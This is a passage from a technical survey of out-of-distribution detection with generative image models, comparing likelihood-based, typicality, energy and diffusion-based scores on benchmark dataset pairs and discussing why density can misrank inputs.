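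The thin shell is the Gaussian's typical set. A distribution's typical set contains the inputs whose loss is within some small $\varepsilon$ of the distribution's entropy, the average loss of its own samples. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed typical sets as the explanation for the inversion on SVHN. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers high density but never generates anything that looks like one.

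Their test uses the average training loss as the reference. For a batch of $M$ inputs, the score is

$$\hat\varepsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_\theta(x_m) - \hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average loss on the training data. A batch is OOD if its average loss is too far from $\hat H$ in either direction. The threshold comes from resampling batches of held-out ID data, which allows for memorisation.

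With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all batches of ten, while rejecting about 1% of ID batches. Larger batches help because averaging over $M$ images shrinks the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$ but leaves the gap between the means unchanged. This helps little when inputs have to be judged one at a time or when batches mix ID and OOD inputs.

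Serrà and colleagues ran a two-sided test of this kind on single images, scoring each image by how far its log-likelihood was from the average. The table compares this score with the raw loss and with their own correction, for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD data | Raw loss | Distance from average | Loss minus FLIF size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
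| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 0.646 | 0.472 | 0.859 |

The two-sided test can detect datasets with very low losses, but it is worse at detecting faces than the raw loss is. An AUROC below 0.5 here means that portraits tend to have losses closer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10's own images do. In a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, for example, the average loss was 2.20 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10, 2.42 for CelebA and 1.19 for SVHN. The losses for SVHN's house numbers are far below the CIFAR-10 average, while those for CelebA's portraits are well within the range for ordinary photographs.

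The effect can occur even when ID and OOD losses have the same mean. If both are normally distributed and the OOD losses have 0.8 times the standard deviation, the two-sided test has an AUROC of 0.43. Such a test can detect only unusual loss values, and two very different kinds of image may be equally hard to predict.

Scoring images in batches does not help in such cases. Nalisnick and colleagues found that, for a Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR images had an average loss closer to the training average than held-out portraits did. Any threshold strict enough to reject the CIFAR images would also reject the portraits. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about a fifth of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each.

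Another method checks whether a flow's code lies on the Gaussian shell that theory predicts. Choi and colleagues tried this as a baseline, and its AUROC was 22.9% on CelebA and 12.3% on small ImageNet pictures. Their Glows mapped the training images from CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with average radii between 42 and 54, not the predicted 55.4. Nalisnick and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the average loss on real data.

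### What each reference assumes

Each correction works only on the kinds of input its reference is suited to. A background model helps with OOD inputs that share the composition of the training data but not its patterns, and a general image model helps with natural pictures. A two-sided test helps with inputs that are much easier or much harder than usual, and an ensemble helps with inputs to which its models assign different losses. For example, a CIFAR-10 model's raw loss detects random static perfectly, but comparing it with a general image model's loss may not. Static is far from both models' training data, so both losses are very high, and nothing in either model's training determines which is higher.

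Published comparisons make it hard to rank the corrections. Serrà and colleagues compiled AUROCs from several groups for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, with 1.000 for WAIC, 0.950 for their own score, 0.912 for the background model and 0.420 for the typicality test. The WAIC figure comes from the experiment that others could not replicate. The typicality figure appears not to be an AUROC, since it equals the 42% of two-image batches that the test rejected. Serrà and colleagues' own two-sided test had an AUROC of 0.845 on single images. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared compressed size with a general image model more evenly, using the same Glows and held-out data, and the matched general model did better on all nine pairs they tested.

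These comparisons date from 2019 and 2020 and used flows and PixelCNN++. By 2025, some defenders of the loss were avoiding the problem instead of correcting for it. Järve and colleagues accept that likelihoods computed on pixels need a correction for low-level complexity, and cite Goodier and Campbell's ratio as the version for diffusion models. But like Ding and colleagues, they score features instead of pixels and subtract no reference. Several detectors for industrial and tabular data published in 2026 also use the denoising error without a reference.

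## The case for other scores from the same model

A more radical response than subtracting a reference is to replace the loss with another measurement of the same trained model. A denoising loss measures only the size of the network's error on an image. Two images with the same error may produce different features inside the network, and its output may react far more to a small change in one image than in the other. For these reasons, Javid and colleagues argue that the loss discards useful information, as do Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *EigenScore*.

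Researchers working on classifiers had to look for other scores much earlier, because a classifier's training loss requires a label.

### Scores from a classifier

A classifier computes a number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the predicted class stands in for the missing label, the cross-entropy is

$$-\log \max_k p_\theta(k \mid x) = \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)} - \max_k f_k(x).$$

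This is minus the log of the maximum softmax probability, the confidence score in Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as $E(x) = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, so that

$$\log \max_k p_\theta(k \mid x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x).$$

ID inputs tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit than OOD inputs. These differences partly cancel when the energy and top logit are added to give the log of the confidence, so Liu and colleagues use the energy alone. For example, logits of 12, 4 and 4 give the same confidence as logits of 5, −3 and −3, 99.9%. But the energies differ, at about −12 and −5, because the second input produced a much weaker response. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, replacing confidence with energy lowered the average FPR95 by 18 percentage points.

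The training objective does not guarantee that energy will work as a score. Adding the same constant to all of an input's logits changes its energy but not its cross-entropy, so training does not directly determine how high any input's energy should be.

Other detectors ignore the logits and measure distances between feature vectors. Let $h$ be the features of the test input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

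$$\min_c\, (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c).$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses the distance $r$ from $h$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training features as its score.

These distances are closely related to a loss. The Mahalanobis distance is twice the negative log-density of a Gaussian centred on the nearest class, apart from a constant. In a feature space with $m$ dimensions, the standard nearest-neighbour density estimate is proportional to $1/r^m$, so its negative log is $m\log r$ plus a constant and ranks inputs exactly as the distance $r$ does. Nearest neighbours did better than a diffusion likelihood on the same features in all six of Järve and colleagues' comparisons. Since both methods estimate density, one simply and the other in a more complicated way, those results are little evidence against density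 as a score in general.

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose an explanation for why logit-based scores work. A classifier learns features that help it recognise its own classes. An object from another class activates few of them, so its logits are small. If the hypothesis is right, the detectors respond only to the absence of familiar features. They should therefore miss a novel object beside a familiar one, because the familiar object still activates its usual features. Feature distances have the same weakness if the network has no feature that responds to the novel object.

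A generative model must predict every pixel, so the novel object at least contributes to its loss. But that contribution may be small if the object is easy to predict.

### The gradient of the loss

A model can have a low loss on an input and still change if it trains on that input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, $\nabla_\theta L(x)$, describes this change, and its length can serve as an OOD score. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass for each evaluation of the loss.

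The high-dimensional Gaussian shows how this differs from the loss. Suppose the model has a mean $\mu$ and a scale $s$ to learn. Apart from a constant, its loss and the derivatives are

$$L(x) = d\log s + \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2s^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{x-\mu}{s^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \log s} = d - \frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{s^2}.$$

With $d = 3{,}072$, $\mu = 0$ and $s = 1$, the gradient at a typical sample has a length of about 96. At the origin, where the loss is lowest, the derivative with respect to the mean is zero but the derivative with respect to the log-scale is 3,072, so the gradient is about 32 times as long as at a typical sample. Training on the origin would shrink the model's scale.

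Real networks have millions of parameters, and some layers have much larger gradients than others. Montazeran and Köthe therefore use a separate gradient norm for each layer and estimate how the norms are jointly distributed on ID data.

### Rebuilding an image in many steps

A diffusion model usually generates images through many small denoising steps, but its training loss measures the error in only one. *Denoising Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Graham, Pinaya and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to a test image at several levels, runs the remaining denoising steps from each, and compares the results with the original. Lift, Map, Detect, the method introduced in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), instead hides part of the image and has the model fill it in.

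A single denoising step returns an average of the possible clean images, but a full chain of steps ends at one of them. This difference can change the scores in the example of two parallel ID sheets, each at distance $m$ from an OOD sheet halfway between them. If we ignore errors within the sheets, a single step under very strong noise has a squared error of $m^2$ for ID inputs and zero for OOD inputs, so the AUROC is 0.

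A random chain of denoising steps ends on one of the two ID sheets. The squared error is then $m^2$ for every OOD input and either 0 or $4m^2$, with equal probability, for an ID input, so the AUROC rises to 0.5. Averaging the error over many chains brings back the inversion, because the average is $2m^2$ for ID inputs and $m^2$ for OOD inputs. Taking the smallest error instead gives almost perfect detection, because at least one chain will probably return an ID input to its own sheet. Multi-step reconstruction can therefore repair an inversion, but the result depends on how the reconstructions are combined.

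Reconstruction is also slow. Javid and colleagues counted 350 evaluations of the network per image for Graham and colleagues' method, which took 3.6 seconds on an A100 graphics processor. Inpainting needed 10,000 evaluations and took just over three minutes. The two methods' average AUROCs over twelve dataset pairs were 0.817 and 0.771, respectively.

### The path to pure noise

Heng and colleagues run the process in the other direction. Their detector, DiffPath, moves a test image along the deterministic path to pure noise and records the network's noise prediction $\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ at each step. From these predictions it computes two numbers:

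$$\sqrt{\sum_t \|\hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\sum_t \|\partial_t \hat\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2}.$$

The first measures how fast the image moves along the path, and the second measures how sharply the path bends. The difference between successive predictions approximates the bend, so the second needs no extra computation.

Heng and colleagues derive the score from a theorem that expresses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions through the squared differences between their ideal noise predictions. The theorem requires a separate model for each distribution, but they found that a single model trained on neither dataset could still map images from both to approximately Gaussian noise. Since the theorem does not determine which distribution has the larger predictions, DiffPath fits a density to the scores of the ID training images and treats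 any unusual score as evidence that the input is OOD.

For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the first score had an AUROC of 0.856 and the second 0.965, both with a model trained on ImageNet. The variational loss had an AUROC of 0.091, but with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and a one-sided score. Serrà and colleagues' two-sided test of an ordinary Glow loss had already reached 0.845 on this pair. Much of the first score's improvement over the variational loss could therefore come from treating unusually low values as suspicious, which one can also do with a loss.

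Heng and colleagues support their approach with an example of two Gaussians with identity covariance and means $a_0$ and $a_1$. Both path statistics are then proportional to the length of the mean, and they conclude that moving the distributions apart makes them easier to distinguish. But if the means are $a$ and $-a$, both statistics are the same for the two distributions however far apart they are, because the statistics measure a path's length and bend but not its direction.

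DiffPath needs only 10 evaluations and about 0.29 seconds per image. In a later benchmark that used a model trained on CelebA for every pair of datasets, its average AUROC was 0.784. It separated CelebA from both CIFAR datasets perfectly, but its AUROC was 0.328 with SVHN as ID data and CelebA as OOD data.

### The ratio of slope to curvature

The gradient of the log-density with respect to the input is available from a single denoising step. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, combine its length with the curvature of the log-density. Let $g(x) = -\nabla\log p(x)$ and let $\kappa(x)$ be the trace of the matrix of derivatives of $g$. For a smooth density, a classical identity states that

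$$\mathbb{E}_P\|g(x)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_P[\kappa(x)].$$

The score is the ratio $T(x) = \|g(x)\|^2/\kappa(x)$, which they expect to be close to 1 for ID inputs. The identity holds only on average, so it does not guarantee this for each input. For a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the ratio is close to 1 for nearly all samples, since $T(x) = \|x\|^2/3072$ has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.026. The origin has the lowest loss, but its ratio is 0, so the detector flags it.

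In that Gaussian, however, the loss also depends only on $\|x\|^2$, so testing whether $T$ is unusual is the same as testing whether the loss is unusually high or low. The ratio can add information only when the density has a more complicated shape.

Computing the full matrix of derivatives would take too much computation, so Barkley and colleagues draw a random vector $v$ and compute how $g$ changes in the direction of $v$. The inner product of that change with $v$ equals the trace on average. At one noise level, this requires a forward pass and one derivative calculation that takes a similar amount of computation. Since values of $T$ differ between models and datasets, the detector fits a density to the values on ID data. For images, it does this at a very light noise level and a moderate one, and uses whichever result more strongly indicates OOD data.

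Barkley and colleagues describe their detector as close in accuracy to the strongest diffusion-based methods. In Javid and colleagues' benchmark, its average AUROC was 0.756, lower than the averages for multi-step reconstruction, inpainting and DiffPath. The choice of diffusion model may explain some of the difference, since Barkley and colleagues report that the model's training data strongly affect the results on images.

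### The uncertainty left after denoising

One can also ask how much the clean images behind a noised image vary around the average that an ideal denoiser returns. Let $D_P(x_t,t)$ be the ideal denoiser for the ID data. The covariance of the possible clean images then follows from how the denoiser's output changes with its input:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_P[x \mid x_t] = \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\alpha_t}\,\frac{\partial D_P(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

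EigenScore uses the sum of the largest eigenvalues of this matrix, which are the variances in the directions of greatest uncertainty. To find these eigenvalues, it starts from a few random directions, shifts the noised image slightly forwards and backwards along each, and takes the changes in the denoised image as the new directions. It makes these perpendicular and repeats the steps until the directions stop changing. The size of the final changes gives the eigenvalues. The detector standardises the sum at each noise level with statistics from the training data, then adds the standardised values across levels.

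The two-sheet example suits this score well because, under strong noise, the covariance retains information about the distance between the ID sheets that the denoiser's output has lost. The uncertainty is greatest for noised inputs near the midpoint between the sheets, where OOD inputs fall more often than ID inputs. Javid and colleagues prove that the total variance is higher on average for OOD inputs at every noise level, including those at which the loss is inverted.

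In other cases the covariance doesn't help distinguish OOD data from ID data. If the ID data come from a standard normal distribution and signal and noise both have weight one half, the denoiser's derivative is 1 everywhere and the variance is 0.5 for every input. EigenScore would therefore have an AUROC of 0.5 against any OOD data. The loss had a lower AUROC (0.195) when the OOD variance was 0.1 and a higher one (0.705) when it was 4.

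Shoushtari and colleagues offer a more general justification, which does not hold up. They derive the identity

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \int \big[\mathrm{MSE}(D_Q,t) - \mathrm{MSE}(D_P,t)\big]\,\sigma_t^{-3}\,dt,$$

where both errors are averages over ID inputs, and conclude that an ID denoiser must have a higher average error on OOD inputs. But the identity compares two denoisers on the same inputs, and a detector has to compare the errors of one denoiser on two kinds of input. The missing part is the difference in difficulty that Javid and colleagues later wrote down in a paper with Shoushtari as a co-author.

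They also wrongly claim in a lemma that all the eigenvalues approach the noise variance $\sigma^2$ as the noise grows. For standard normal data with added noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the remaining variance is $\sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, which approaches 1. Javid and colleagues give the correct limit, the covariance of the ID data. In that limit the eigenvalues are the same for every input, so the advice to avoid heavy noise still holds. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, increasing the number of noise levels from five to ten lowered EigenScore's AUROC from 0.778 to 0.627.

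Shoushtari and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.869 for EigenScore over twelve dataset pairs. They chose the noise levels separately for each pair, using validation sets that contained 500 OOD images, which would not be available for unforeseen inputs. With the same settings for every pair, the average was 0.834. The largest change was for CIFAR-100 against CelebA, where the AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.448. The plain denoising error had an average AUROC of 0.652 when they compared the two scores at the same noise levels. EigenScore therefore improves considerably on the loss, but it takes 7,000 evaluations and 9.5 seconds per image.

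### Sensitivity inside the network

DUO, the detector of Javid and colleagues, measures sensitivity at a layer inside the denoising network instead of at the output. Let $\phi(x_t)$ be the features at that layer. The detector shifts the noised image by a small distance $\delta$ in each of 32 random directions $v_j$ and records the responses

$$r_j = \frac{\phi(x_t + \delta v_j) - \phi(x_t - \delta v_j)}{2\delta}.$$

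The sensitivity score is the sum of the three largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between these responses. It is high when small changes to the image have a large effect on the features in a few dominant directions.

A one-dimensional example shows how a feature's sensitivity to the input can distinguish ID from OOD inputs when its value cannot. Let ID inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, with the feature $\phi(x) = x$, and let OOD inputs be uniform between 2 and 2.5, with $\phi(x) = 2(x-2)$. The feature is uniform between 0 and 1 in both cases, so no detector that uses only its value can do better than chance. But its slope is 1 for every ID input and 2 for every OOD input.

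Later layers may cancel these differences, which is the reason for using an inner layer. In four dataset pairs, the most sensitive inner layers separated the average ID and OOD scores more widely than the output did. With SVHN as the OOD data, the difference at the output was close to zero or had the wrong sign.

No OOD images are available for choosing the layer, so DUO uses rotated or upside-down ID images. It selects the layer whose sensitivity best separates these from the originals, then keeps the three of five noise levels at which the score varies least across ordinary ID images. Like the choice of a reference model, the choice of rotations is a guess about what OOD inputs will be like.

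Javid and colleagues also tried choosing the layer and noise levels with real OOD images, which raised the average AUROC from 0.897 to 0.920. For the models trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, these images came from CelebA, which was also one of the test datasets. All of the net improvement came from the three pairs with CelebA as the OOD data. The average over the other nine pairs fell slightly.

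DUO adds the loss back in at the end. After standardising both scores on ID data, it computes

$$S(x) = \gamma\, z_{\text{loss}}(x) + (1-\gamma)\, z_{\text{sensitivity}}(x).$$

The weight $\gamma$ also comes from the rotated images, and is 0.21 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for CelebA. Using a positive weight assumes that OOD inputs raise the loss. Suppose OOD inputs raise the sensitivity by two standard deviations, the two scores are uncorrelated, and all distributions are normal with equal variance. Sensitivity alone then has an AUROC of 0.92. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the combination has an AUROC of 0.95 if OOD inputs raise the loss by two standard deviations, but 0.89 if they lower it by one.

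The results on real images show the same trade-off. Adding the loss raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.995 with SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, but lowered it from 0.899 to 0.839 with CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data.

### Twelve dataset pairs

The table compares these scores on the benchmark of Javid and colleagues. "Loss" is the plain denoising error, standardised on ID data at each of five light to moderate noise levels and then averaged. "Multi-step" is Graham and colleagues' reconstruction, and "sensitivity" is DUO without the loss. The last row gives the number of network evaluations per image.

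| ID data | OOD data | Loss | Multi-step | Inpainting | DiffPath | SCOPED | EigenScore | Sensitivity | DUO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.922 | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.892 | 0.965 | 0.991 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.928 | 0.848 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.944 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.558 | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.964 | 0.877 | 0.888 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
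| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.601 | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.553 | 0.880 | 0.861 | 0.876 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.148 | 0.944 | 0.821 | 0.729 | 0.658 | 0.810 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.827 | 0.642 | 0.834 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.873 | 0.800 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.524 | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.475 | 0.446 | 0.642 | 0.633 | 0.657 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.122 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.724 | 0.582 | 0.661 | 0.899 | 0.839 |
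| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.697 | 0.496 | 0.595 | 0.887 | 0.821 | 0.427 | 0.501 | 0.544 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.780 | 0.919 | 0.800 | 0.992 | 0.861 | 0.995 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.972 | 0.749 | 0.941 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.866 | 0.994 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.872 | 0.328 | 0.932 | 0.994 | 0.900 | 0.996 |
| Average | | 0.704 | 0.817 | 0.771 | 0.784 | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.856 | 0.897 |
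| Evaluations | | 5 | 350 | 10,000 | 10 | about 4 | 7,000 | 192 | 197 |

Every other score has a higher average than the plain loss, but mainly because of two pairs, CIFAR-10 against SVHN and CIFAR-100 against SVHN. Without them, the loss averages 0.818, above multi-step reconstruction (0.799), DiffPath (0.795), SCOPED (0.783) and inpainting (0.768). Only EigenScore (0.859), sensitivity (0.839) and DUO (0.893) still average higher. A fair evaluation of a detector has to include the two pairs, since nobody knows in advance which inputs will cause an inversion. But the averages without them show that the advantage of several newer scores comes from avoiding inversions, and that on other inputs these scores are often worse than five evaluations of the loss.

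The loss has a higher AUROC than sensitivity on seven of the twelve pairs and a higher AUROC than EigenScore on six. It does particularly well when CelebA is the ID data and CIFAR is the OOD data, and when SVHN is the ID data, because the OOD images are then harder to model and tend to have a higher loss.

The loss, sensitivity and DUO can be compared directly because they use the same denoisers and come from the same experiment. Comparisons with the other scores are less certain. The figures for multi-step reconstruction, inpainting and DiffPath match those in the earlier table by Shoushtari and colleagues to three decimals, so they are probably not an independent replication. The DiffPath results also come from one CelebA model throughout, while the denoisers behind the loss and DUO were trained on each ID dataset. Every test used 500 ID and 500 OOD images, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard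 error of about 0.02. The difference between EigenScore and DUO on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is much smaller than this.

Both papers also include a diffusion model's negative log-likelihood as a baseline, with an average AUROC of 0.584. With SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it reached only 0.635, while the denoising loss reached 0.993 and Kirichenko and colleagues' flows exceeded 0.98. A likelihood that does so badly on an easy pair was probably implemented poorly, and comparing a new score with it exaggerates the benefit of abandoning the loss.

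### Larger images and robot data

Other scores can also rank OOD images as more in-distribution than ID images. With 64×64 ImageNet images as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, multi-step reconstruction had an AUROC of 0.208, although it reached 0.944 with CIFAR-10 as ID data. On the same ImageNet test, inpainting reached 0.901 and DUO 0.952. With Textures as OOD data instead, inpainting fell to 0.486 and DUO to 0.813, and a later version of DiffPath did best, at 0.860.

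DUO's clearest success was with portraits of 256 by 256 pixels. Its AUROC was 0.999 against both animal faces and microscope images. EigenScore had 0.532 and 0.899 on the same datasets, and DiffPath had 0.593 and 0.998.

Near-OOD results vary just as much. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, DiffPath had an AUROC of 0.993 on Tiny ImageNet but 0.554 on CIFAR-100, though both contain small photographs of objects. The Tiny ImageNet pictures had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and DiffPath may have detected traces of the resizing. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, no score in the table had an AUROC above 0.657.

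Some of these scores also work on data from simulated robots. Barkley and colleagues trained one controller to make a simulated humanoid stand and another to make it walk. They trained a separate diffusion model on each controller's transitions. Each transition consists of an observation, an action, the next observation and the reward, so the model learns what tends to follow an action, as a world model does. The ratio $T$ stayed close to 1 on transitions from the task the model was trained on, and was higher and more variable on transitions from the other task. They call the two tasks trivially separable. However, the tasks have different rewards, and each transition includes the reward, so the reward alone may have been enough to tell them apart.

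Javid and colleagues made a harder test with diffusion models that plan the movements of three simulated robots. Each model learned from the movements of controllers of one quality, and DUO had to detect movements from controllers of another. It detected random movements with an AUROC of at least 0.997. The AUROC was 0.513 to 0.579 when the model had trained on a mixed collection gathered while a controller was learning, and the OOD data came from the medium-quality controller alone. With the two datasets swapped, it was 0.869 to 0.991. The low figures are not necessarily a failure, because the medium-quality movements resemble part of the mixed collection, and under Zhang and colleagues' definition, data inside the training distribution are not OOD.

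## Does the score fail because models are imperfect or because loss is the wrong quantity?

A Glow model trained on photographs may give house numbers a lower loss than photographs for either of two reasons. The model may have estimated the density of photographs badly, making it high at house numbers when the true density there is low. In that case, better models should fix the score. Or the estimate may be roughly right, and density does not measure familiarity, so even a perfect model would fail.

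### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, blame the quantity. A density is probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume. If an invertible function $f$ re-describes each input $x$ as $z = f(x)$, the density becomes

$$p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

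The density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where $f$ pushes them together. But $z$ still describes the same input as $x$, because $x$ can be recovered from $z$. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector should classify an input the same way whether it is given $x$ or $z$. A detector based on the loss violates this principle because its score changes with the density.

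A one-variable example shows this. As before, ID inputs are standard normal, and OOD inputs are normal with the same mean and twice the standard deviation. The exact negative log-likelihood then has the best possible AUROC, 0.705. If we replace each $x$ with $u = \Phi(x)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the ID data, the ID inputs become uniform between 0 and 1. A perfect model therefore assigns a density of 1, and a loss of 0, everywhere in that interval. OOD inputs also fall in the interval, so their loss is 0 too. With ties counted as half, the AUROC is 0.5. A two-sided test does no better, because every loss equals the average.

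The OOD inputs are as detectable as before. About a third of them now fall in the outermost 5% of the interval, and a detector given their location would still reach an AUROC of 0.705. The likelihood ratio keeps its AUROC because the change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor. This is one reason Le Lan and Dinh prefer ratios, although a ratio requires an explicit guess about the anomalies. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method, not merely a fix for density.

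Other coordinates can reverse the ranking. With $z = \Phi(\sqrt{2}\,x)$, the ID density at $z$ is $e^{x^2/2}/\sqrt{2}$, so the rarest values of $x$ have the highest density and the perfect model's AUROC drops to 0.295. Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for any continuous target density $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number, stretching a single coordinate at the rate $p_X(x)/s(x)$ produces new coordinates in which each point has exactly the density $s(x)$.

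Fixing the overall shape of the distribution does not help either. They show that in two or more dimensions, for any inlier and outlier, some continuous invertible map swaps the densities of the two points and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. For uniform data, the map rotates the space around their midpoint by half a turn, and the rotation decreases to zero further out. Features that follow an exact Gaussian could therefore still have an outlier at the centre. This matters for likelihoods computed from learned features, because knowing the features' distribution doesn't show that they suit the task.

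Coordinate changes occur in practice because cameras and file formats stretch brightness. Suppose a format stores the square root of each brightness value, measured from 0 to 1. Take a dark picture with brightness 0.04 throughout and a bright one with 0.81. The new format raises the dark picture's loss relative to the bright one's by $\log_2 4.5 \approx 2.17$ bits per dimension, about twice the gap in loss between CIFAR-10 and SVHN under Glow.

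Le Lan and Dinh also built an example in ordinary pixel values. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and nearly all the rest are shades of black. (Their printed formula gives a far smaller share of white pixels, but the densities they calculate require this one.) The black pixels are spread over a colour volume a thousand times larger than that of the white ones, so the two groups have equal density. With a perfect model, both the loss and a two-sided test miss the white pixels, which a human viewer would pick out at once, and flag a particular dark grey instead.

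These examples prove that a perfect model can fail, but they don't show that the choice of coordinates caused the failure on SVHN's house numbers. PixelCNN++ assigns a probability to each of a finite number of possible images, and relabelling the images leaves those probabilities unchanged, yet it still ranks SVHN and CIFAR-10 the wrong way round. Le Lan and Dinh concede that their construction does not carry over directly to discrete inputs, but they argue that someone still has to decide which inputs count as distinct, and that this choice affects the probabilities in a similar way.

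### High density with almost no probability

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can give images of house numbers a high density yet never generate them. The region around these images may have too little volume to hold much probability, as happens at the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

They illustrate this with a mixture of two distant Gaussians in three dimensions. The ID component is a sheet, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in two directions and a much smaller $\varepsilon$ in the third. The other component is a thread, wide in one direction only, and has a tiny weight $\delta$. At their centres, the thread's density divided by the sheet's is approximately

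$$\frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$, the thread is a thousand times denser than the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from it.

With more dimensions, the numbers need not be so extreme. Suppose the thin directions are a hundredth as wide as the wide ones, and the OOD images vary in 100 fewer directions than the ID images. The ratio is then $\delta \times 10^{200}$, so a component the model would practically never sample could still have an enormous density.

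This suggests a test that uses local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's distribution extends around an input. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate it by counting the directions in which a small change to the code moves the image appreciably. Their detector flags an input if its loss is high, or if its loss and dimension are both low. The table gives some of their AUROCs.

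| ID data | OOD data | Flow, loss only | Flow, loss and dimension | Diffusion, loss only | Diffusion, loss and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The metric is biased in favor of the combined score. That score uses two thresholds, which can be set in many ways for each false-alarm rate, and the figures report the best setting in hindsight. The combined score therefore cannot do worse than the loss alone, so the bottom row is uninformative. It also cannot fall below 0.5, even if the dimension estimate is useless, so 0.5 is the fair baseline for the inverted pairs. Against that baseline, the MNIST and SVHN results are still strong evidence that the overrated images lie in low-dimensional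 regions, but the CelebA results are much weaker.

### The case for misestimation

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failure to imperfect models. They assume that the distribution behind CIFAR-10 would not produce a house number even in infinitely many samples. If so, the true density at house numbers is zero, and any finite loss on one is an estimation error. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also raised this possibility. Changing the coordinates makes no difference, because a density of zero stays zero under any invertible map. The example with $\Phi$ works only because its ID and OOD distributions have the same support (the set of inputs that a distribution can produce).

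Nalisnick and colleagues offer the rival account, the typical-set explanation. If it describes the data and not only the model, it implies that images of house numbers fall inside the distribution of photographs. Zhang and colleagues raise three objections to this.

They first point out that no detector can be perfect if the supports overlap. This is true but matters little, since an overlap with a probability of $10^{-300}$ would not noticeably reduce a detector's accuracy.

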